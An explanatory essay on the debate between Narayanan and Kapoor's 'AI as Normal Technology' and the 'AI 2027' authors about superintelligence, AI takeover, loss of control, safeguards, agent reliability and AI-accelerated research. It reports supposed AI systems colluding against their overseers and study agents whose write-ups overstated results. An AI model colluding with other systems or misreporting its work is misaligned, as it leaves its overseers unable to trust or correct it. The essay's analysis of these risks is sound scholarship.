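Narayanan disputes the idea of superintelligence. He told Kokotajlo that most tasks are like writing, not chess. Computing power limits how well people play chess, so a machine with more of it can far outperform them. Writing, he argued, is limited by disagreement about what good writing is, by writers' lack of knowledge that can only be gained by experimenting on people, and by how much any text can persuade. Running a million copies of an AI at 50 times the speed would not remove these limits.

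Kokotajlo answered that AI would meet his definition of superintelligence if it were slightly better than the best humans at everything, including writing, and that it would not have to be far better at anything. Narayanan then asked why such a small lead would make anything go dramatically faster, since nobody would expect GDP to increase tenfold if humans got a little better at something.

Kokotajlo replied by pointing to the spread in human performance. In many fields, he said, most professionals are about equally good, a few work twice as fast, and the very best work four times as fast. Given that spread, he said, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of what is possible lay just above the best person anyone has seen. He thought the best researchers were orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, though the best plumber might be only twice as fast.

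Narayanan objected that making a surgeon faster does not make the whole hospital faster. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times as productive by saving trips to the library, but looking up facts was only one step of the work. The slowest task limits the speed of a job, and the least productive sector limits the economy. The size of this effect depends on how much of the work stays slow. If AI does half of a job 25 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 1.9 times as fast. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the job by the same factor, the whole job goes more than seven times as fast.

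Kokotajlo answered this too, by comparing whole organizations, which have to get past every bottleneck. He estimated that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. American factories switched from cars to planes during the Second World War, and he supposed that superintelligences could manage a similar conversion in a third or a fifth of the time. This is a better argument than the one about individual talent, because SpaceX achieved its lead despite failed tests and late equipment. But SpaceX is one exceptionally successful company, picked in hindsight. It can also redesign its own factory, while anyone who wanted to redesign the courts and hospitals in the same way would need the government's permission.

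Narayanan's argument also has a large exception. He said that AI research is "a purely computational problem", which groups it with chess rather than writing. The comparison with writing therefore gives no reason to doubt the first half of Kokotajlo's story, in which AI speeds up AI research. It applies only to what the resulting systems could do for everyone else.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and another co-author of "AI 2027", disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about limits in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's written reply to them from the summer of 2025. Their essay had predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the limit. Alexander saw no reason to put the limit there. He wrote that the fastest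 human runs at about 25 miles an hour, and nobody concludes that this is the speed of light. He also argued that forecasting had improved within a generation, as researchers identified exceptional forecasters and then learned to combine their judgments, so anyone who had said in 1980 that it had reached its limit would have been wrong.

In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had misread them. By human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, so they expect the limit to move as data and training improve. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, and that a trained team with simple software can achieve almost all the accuracy that is possible. This can be tested by comparing an AI with such a team. But on Limitless, Narayanan put the claim more loosely, saying AI would be "equal to humans operating with the help of AI".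 It is nearly impossible for people to lose that comparison, since they can always copy the AI's answer.

### Capability and power

When Kevin Roose, a host of Hard Fork, went from describing AI systems as more capable to describing them as more powerful, Narayanan objected that Roose had changed the subject. "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," he said. He argued that it also depends on the environment in which the system is deployed, which people control. They could, for instance, forbid AI to own wealth.

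Kokotajlo accepted this distinction in principle but thought it would not last in practice. He predicted that a company that had built superintelligence would tell the government that China was about to deploy its own version in the economy and the army. The government would then cut regulations and let the company's systems run the factories. Kokotajlo imagined Narayanan in 2028, writing op-eds against all this while the president shouted him down. He expected Narayanan to lose that fight, but was not saying that he should. He wanted to intervene before anyone had superintelligence, and if the world reached March 2028 in his scenario, he would probably give up and spend time with his family.

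He also offered an analogy in which a million aliens land, each slightly better than the best humans at everything, and their population doubles every six months. He said they would outnumber us within a few years. (From a million, it takes 13 doublings, or six and a half years.) Narayanan replied that all of this "is a choice", and one he thought people would not make. He also objected to imagining humans on one side and AI on the other, because this assumes that the AI systems would all work together. He wanted engineers to design them so that the best defence against a malfunctioning system is another system. Alexander replied that there is no defence if both systems are misaligned. In the worst ending of "AI 2027", the American and Chinese systems are supposed to guard against each other but strike a deal instead.

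Narayanan had several reasons for expecting people to choose well. He thought AI companies were less powerful than they looked. If they sought an authoritarian partnership with the government, he expected the public to resist, because surveys show Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI. Special economic zones also need subsidies and new laws, and he thought refusing those would be much easier than halting development. He added that most people outside Silicon Valley would find even the utopian version of Kokotajlo's future dystopian. But the surveys don't show whether the public could defeat a lobby backed by the president.

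The argument is weakest on military AI, which Narayanan's essay excludes. When the Hard Fork hosts asked why, he said that it "could be an Achilles heel of the whole framework" and that he was still researching it. He thought military arms races unlikely but didn't yet understand them well enough to say so in print. Outside the military, he expected citizens to rise up if, say, a country put AI in charge of criminal justice, even if that gave the country an advantage over its rivals. The public hardly sees weapons programmes, so they do not face that check. The AI Futures Project called the military central to any arms race and pointed out that the Defense Department had just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, which in "AI 2027" does not happen until late 2026.

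Near the end of the debate, Narayanan said that he too would retire if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI, even before superintelligence. He would therefore retire at an earlier point than Kokotajlo would, and they disagree here mostly about how likely national policy is to take that course.

### Who has to be careful

Kokotajlo expected AI companies to lose control of their systems. He liked the idea of building safeguards on the assumption that any given AI may be untrustworthy, but he doubted that the companies would invest enough in them while racing to automate their own research. Narayanan said it didn't matter much what OpenAI did. He thought the safeguards had to come from the organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and law firms, each in a form that suits its own business.

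Narayanan's example was Air Canada, whose website chatbot gave a customer false information. The airline had to compensate the customer. Narayanan recalled that the case was about loyalty programmes "or something like that", but according to a February 2024 news report listed with his EFF interview, the chatbot had invented a refund policy. He concluded that if even a simple chatbot exposes a company to liability, companies will have to develop good safeguards before they attempt anything more serious. He also counted insurance as a safeguard, and a start-up was already selling it against such mistakes.

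Kokotajlo agreed that most companies were currently cautious. He did not think this would last once superintelligence arrived, because he expected the profits from letting it work unsupervised to be huge in many fields. Narayanan expected the gains from unsupervised work to be small, for the reasons he had given about writing, and thought few companies would accept large risks to get them. He also denied that supervision has to mean a person approving every decision, which would be slow.

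Alexander's objection is harder to answer because it is about the present. He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Their essay's evidence included software that predicts sepsis, which a hospital buys after long deliberation. Alexander wrote that 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred a survey in which few doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion. The two surveys evidently measured different things. But Narayanan wants hospitals to supervise AI, and a hospital can't supervise what its doctors do on their phones. Malpractice law still applies to those doctors, as Narayanan would say, but only after something has gone wrong.

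Alexander's other example was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, after an untested update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse. The company briefly took it down, then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it questions. Air Canada had to pay because one customer could show a loss and identify the company that caused it. When the harm is spread over millions of people, or nobody can trace it, liability gives a company much less reason to be careful.

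Roose had made a related point in April, when he told Narayanan that OpenAI was reportedly giving its safety testers less time. Narayanan said he was not confident the market would correct this, and that it would take constant work by regulators and journalists. But he asked Roose what would happen if developers released models with no safeguards at all. Roose said that someone might use one to create a pathogen. Narayanan answered that people could already strip the safeguards from freely available models. Casey Newton, the other host, found this "a bit glib", because the danger depends on how easy AI makes it to do harm. Narayanan agreed that ease matters when teenagers make fake nude images of their classmates, but said that "if it takes three extra clicks", this won't stop anyone who wants to destroy the world. Newton's argument was stronger, because a model that replaces years of training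 removes a much larger obstacle than a few extra clicks.

Alexander used a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects you from everyone except Mossad, and nothing protects you from Mossad. Intelligence agencies know this, so they don't rely on computer security alone and take great care that their own agents are loyal. Alexander thought that safeguards around an AI would similarly work while it was roughly as capable as people, but that beyond that point its loyalty would matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan had been far less confident when talking to Kokotajlo, who asked him to suppose that superintelligence did arrive by the end of 2027. Narayanan said that he would then have been massively wrong about timing, and that if capabilities raced ahead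 while research on safeguards did not, "then we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said that he would be much more optimistic if there were another 15 years. Much of their disagreement about safety therefore comes from their different expectations about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Narayanan worried that "AI 2027" might help cause the race it describes. If each side believes that the other will suspend the normal rules to win, each has a reason to do so first. Kokotajlo called this his "number one concern" about the scenario and said that if he regretted publishing it on his deathbed, this would probably be why. He was gambling that it would do more to alert people than to encourage the race, since the companies were already aiming for this future and would make the argument about China themselves within a year. He insisted that the scenario was a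 prediction, not a recommendation. He has since written a recommendation, "AI 2040: Plan A", which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

Narayanan's forecast can affect the outcome too. One of the Hard Fork hosts feared that sceptics were lulling people, as *Scientific American* had in 1940 when it told readers not to lose sleep over the atomic bomb in an article called "Don't Worry, It Can't Happen". Narayanan said that many people judged his work by its title alone, that his sceptical posts got 10 or 100 times the attention of his posts about AI's progress, and that he tried not to give that audience only what it wanted. This is a fair defence of his conduct, but his forecast relies on people keeping AI under control because they see the danger of handing over power. Those who take "normal" to mean harmless will have less reason to do so.

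The two camps also disagree about how to act on a danger that may not exist. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero, and they include catastrophic misalignment in that class. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements settled the matter. They put nuclear war in a different class. Alexander replied that forecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten. He added that in early March 2020 people called a COVID pandemic unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions.

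The asteroid example supports Alexander's argument. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid because a 2 percent chance of impact was too high to ignore. Someone who thinks the theory of misalignment has a 10 percent chance of being right, and that disaster is 20 percent likely if it is, gets the same 2 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the astronomers had an orbit to calculate, while nobody has grounds for either of these numbers. That is true, but it doesn't justify treating the odds as zero.

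### What the two camps signed

In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying that he mostly talked past them and that they would probably do the same to him. They preferred moderated conversations, some of which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had been organizing. At a two-day workshop in July, members of both camps had looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. On 12 November 2025, the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing eleven points of agreement.

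The first two points of agreement depend on "strong AGI", defined here as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. This is a more demanding standard than the AGI of Narayanan's 2024 interviews. Everyone agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. This makes their thesis falsifiable, after they had nearly made it unfalsifiable in September by calling it "almost tautological".

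Both camps thought it possible that AI would match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI not discovering new science on its own. Kokotajlo's side agreed to this "only barely". His median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and that of their co-author Thomas Larsen from 2031 to 2033. Narayanan's side conceded nothing by signing, since "probably not before 2029" is a much weaker claim than the 1 percent he had given Kokotajlo a year earlier.

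Narayanan moved further on policy. In June he had said that it didn't matter much what AI companies did. In November he signed a call for independent auditors to evaluate AI systems while companies are still training them, and for stronger protection of whistleblowers. He also agreed that rapid, secret improvements in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. That danger is hard to explain if the risks arise only when hospitals and law firms use the systems. The camps also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's systems must not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons or data centres.

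The two sides still disagreed strongly about how strong AGI could be built and what would happen afterward. Kokotajlo's side thought it more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade, and that alignment would then be essential because other safeguards would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that no laboratory could build strong AGI by scaling up language models, because AI would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Alexander had complained that he could not get a timetable from them, and this estimate was the closest they had come to giving one.

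In a footnote to the September guide, which the joint statement quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

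## Self-improving AI, reliability and jobs: the appearances of 2026

In July 2026 Narayanan made that caveat, previously a footnote, the first claim of a keynote lecture at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. He published an edited transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), in AI as Normal Technology. He said his framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

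Podcast titles make him sound like a debunker. In March the comedian Adam Conover interviewed him and Kapoor for Factually!'s *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026). Their earlier episode of the show was titled *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2024). But in Seoul he said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI in scale to the industrial revolution. A listener who knew only the titles would also not expect him to make his framework conditional on something that leading AI companies say they are racing to build. On 9 October he was a guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

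### A small gain in reliability

Narayanan began with the gap between what people could use AI for and what they do use it for. Part of the reason is that people adopt technology slowly, but he also suspected that users know something about AI's practical limits that the industry doesn't. Unreliability is their most common complaint, so his group tried to measure it separately from capability. He had already discussed a "capability and reliability gap" in 2024 in TWIML AI's *AI Agents*, a podcast interview about systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

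An agent with 70 percent accuracy may solve the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan said none of the agent benchmarks his group had examined distinguishes between these cases.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, devised a measure that does. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, and give the task a score of (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails at it, scores 1. An agent with a steady 70 percent chance of success scores 0.16 in the long run, and one with even chances scores zero. This is one of twelve metrics, which they sort into four groups:

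| Group | What it measures | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result, in the same way and at the same cost, each time | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Already near the maximum for failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its success | Better matched on average, but not always better at picking out its failures |
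| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Markedly fewer violations |

The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, then reworded the instructions, altered formats and deliberately made tools fail. Narayanan told the conference that accuracy had risen sharply over about 24 months, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The reliability gain was moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks.

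Part of this contrast comes from how the group computes overall reliability. The score leaves out safety, which improved noticeably, because an average would hide rare disasters. Two-ninths of the score measures resistance to tool failures and format changes, where most models had little room to improve. Another ninth measures whether an agent takes the same route to its answer each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. But the most worrying result, that even the newest models often fail at tasks they can solve, doesn't depend on the averaging.

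Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews what they write.

### Decide, execute, deliver

Software engineers adopted agents early, and Narayanan uses them as his main evidence that AI is not replacing workers. He divides their work into three layers. In the first, they decide what to build, which includes finding out what customers need and writing a specification. In the second, they write and debug the code. In the third, they deliver the product, which means testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to answer for it. AI compresses only the middle layer, which he said was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.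 In *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, an interview for Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Narayanan compared the change to a sandwich whose bun grows while the meat shrinks.

If coding is a third of the job, even free and instant code makes an engineer only 1.5 times as productive. That is a good answer to people who expect AI to make engineers ten times as productive and companies to need a tenth as many. But Narayanan went further and said the data "completely contradicted" their reasoning. He was referring to companies that had blamed AI for layoffs, and he said all those companies were under financial pressure. A company short of money also has a strong reason to replace staff with software, so financial pressure and AI could both explain the layoffs.

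He also argued that when work becomes cheaper, people want more of it done. He said each new generation of programming tools made engineers almost ten times as productive, yet their number has grown by a factor of about 10,000. He explained the growth in the number of radiologists since Hinton's prediction the same way. The Mayo Clinic's hiring is consistent with this, but it is one hospital, and an ageing population would need more scans with or without AI.

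Translators are a harder test because, by his account, AI came close to human quality in translation almost a decade ago. He said their employment has stayed more or less stable and is projected to change little over the next decade. If so, AI can come close to human quality without eliminating a profession within ten years. But he explained the stability by saying there is no limit to how much people can translate. In that case, the volume of translation has presumably grown a great deal while the number of translators has not, so machines now do nearly all the added work, and stable employment doesn't show whether translators' pay has held up.

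In the Fortune interview Narayanan was less cheerful about the jobs that survive. He thought the bigger risk might be "janitorial work", in which machines do most of the thinking and people take the blame when something goes wrong. Specialists in AI ethics call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. By contrast, the crane operator in his usual comparison controls the machine. He said the bad outcome was not inevitable, because design choices would determine which of the two roles people had.

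Narayanan expects people to shift their effort from building systems to evaluating them, and suggested that perhaps half the papers at a conference like ICML should be about evaluation. He opposed automating peer review because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. All this assumes that judgment will remain hard to automate.

### Four kinds of progress

Narayanan then considered what would happen if a company achieved recursive self-improvement within a year. He called it "a little bit silly" to assume, as many people in AI do, that AGI and superintelligence would follow almost automatically. He distinguished self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and said that none implies any of the others.

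Self-improvement could mean only that a model suggests changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan called this glorified hyperparameter search, meaning the routine tuning of a model's settings. It could also mean replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world, hundreds of thousands of people. He expected the near-term version to make models faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those improvements. He did not expect it to produce humanlike AI, because that needs creativity, which nobody knows how to test for. He also said that today's systems can't sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it, as people can, and that researchers on continual learning mostly try to stop models from forgetting things instead.

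Narayanan argued that the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor. Weather is chaotic, so nobody will be able to forecast it precisely a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. In most other tasks, he said, people are limited more by their learning and tools than by their biology, so better AI also makes them more capable. His goal, which he called "co-superintelligence", was for people working with AI to stay ahead of AI acting alone.

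Narayanan conceded that in one sense AGI is already here, since today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. In 2024 he had used the term to mean AI that could automate any economically valuable task, so this was a much weaker claim. He said that people still need to make AI reliable, connect it to existing systems, supply it with the unwritten knowledge of each profession and change the regulations, and that none of this would be solved in the lab.

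Work by Narayanan's own group suggests that some of the improvement in reliability will come from developers. Rabanser and colleagues urge developers to design agents for reliability, and they take the gains in safety and calibration as a sign that companies have been training for those qualities.

Whether the four kinds of progress are separate depends on which version of self-improvement he means. Automated tuning clearly doesn't imply the other three. But an AI that had replaced the creativity of every AI researcher would already have much of what he says humanlike AI lacks. The clinical trials show that cures would come slowly, not that superintelligence would. Kokotajlo's definition concerns how well an AI thinks, and a system that met it could exist for years before its first drug was approved.

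Near the end, Narayanan said there is "no world" in which something an AI company does in a lab will put everyone out of work. This is a much stronger claim than his opening one, in which he allowed for a discontinuity that would make past experience a poor guide.

### "Against safety"

Narayanan was harshest about people who imagine AI owning and running companies and ask only whether that AI will be aligned. He said such a future would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, whatever the AI's goals. He told them that by treating it as inevitable and hoping alignment would solve the problem, they were "against safety, not for safety". He wanted people to prevent that future through policy and politics.

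He is right that alignment would not make such a world democratic. But the charge applies only to people who accept that world as inevitable, and his best-known opponents don't. Kokotajlo wants to stop the race before anyone has superintelligence. Alignment also matters long before AI runs companies. Narayanan accepted this in November 2025, when he signed the statement that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. He also predicted to Cotra that chief executives may have to leave strategy to AI, which is close to the future he now tells others not to accept.

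### Proofs and eureka moments

In Seoul, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to having eureka moments, in which someone finds a surprising connection between unrelated fields. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and described his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that needed testing.

The exception for narrow domains may be wider than it sounds. Narayanan called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", but a computer can check a formal proof even when the idea behind it is surprising. If a model generates many ideas and a proof checker filters out the ones that fail, the system can produce some creative work without anyone having to measure creativity. His claim is stronger for choosing questions, because a proof checker can't test whether a question was worth asking.

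### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Narayanan told the conference that his group was testing agents on AI research problems whose human solutions were not yet public. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported the results that summer. Its design matches the one he described, and he is its last author.

They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

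The agents did all the engineering without help, and the reviewers found some of their proposed directions impressive. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of results on small or artificial datasets. They requested dozens of reviews from other AI systems but never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

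Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that a machine had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. But the agents stopped with hours left and more than half their model budget unspent, so lack of time does not explain the failure. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their known views could have influenced the study, and said they had recruited collaborators who did not all share them. These collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. The difference matters for the keynote's argument because developers may find it easier to fix an agent that gets stuck than to give an agent an ability it lacks.

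A second test measured results instead of relying on reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't match the human method.

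This supports Narayanan's conclusion but not quite his explanation. The agents failed at Epoch AI's task even though its numerical score made it checkable. A proof checker gives an exact answer quickly, whereas a training run is expensive and its result varies by chance. The quality and cost of the feedback may therefore matter more than whether a task is checkable. Owen and Bye also wrote that progress had been exceptionally fast and that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

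### Faster research, shorter forecasts

The strongest evidence against Narayanan came in November from inside Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had therefore made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent.

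Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She had joined METR but had not worked on the report. In her 2025 conversation with Narayanan, she had asked for this kind of information from inside the companies.

The acceleration and the failed research papers can both be real. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat his argument about bottlenecks, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 42 percent of the research a hundred times as fast and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go 1.7 times as fast, and speeding up AI's share further would barely help. But AI could equally be giving a smaller boost to nearly everything, and then the acceleration could continue. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found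 no bottleneck that would stop it. The British government's AI Security Institute gives some support to the first possibility, that AI speeds up only part of the research. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says that AI proposes and tests ideas in some projects, but that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Lifland and his colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts are volatile, as Kokotajlo had moved his median for a similar milestone back to 2030 a year earlier. The biggest reason for the new dates is a single report about one company.

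They do, however, offer a good test of the keynote. Lifland and colleagues expect the second milestone may follow the first within months, while Narayanan says the first does not imply the second. He will have been right to separate them if other work stays beyond AI for years after superhuman AI researchers arrive. If AI beats experts at everything soon after, that part of his argument will have been wrong, even if adoption is slow.

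### An objection from the other side

Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, thinks Narayanan concedes too much to the industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave in November, she asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", since in her view AI still doesn't work as advertised. She agreed with him that "doomers" exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she argued that calling AI normal presents it as the next step in inevitable progress, and she cited the historian David Noble on how corporate and military interests shape what engineers build.

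Part of her complaint is a misunderstanding. She takes "normal" to mean mundane, a reading Narayanan has repeatedly denied. He also told Fortune that the "snake oil" criticism mostly doesn't apply to generative AI. Her point about inevitability is harder to dismiss. He insists that people can choose how to use AI, but he told the audience in Seoul that "we will definitely get there" when describing the economic transformation.
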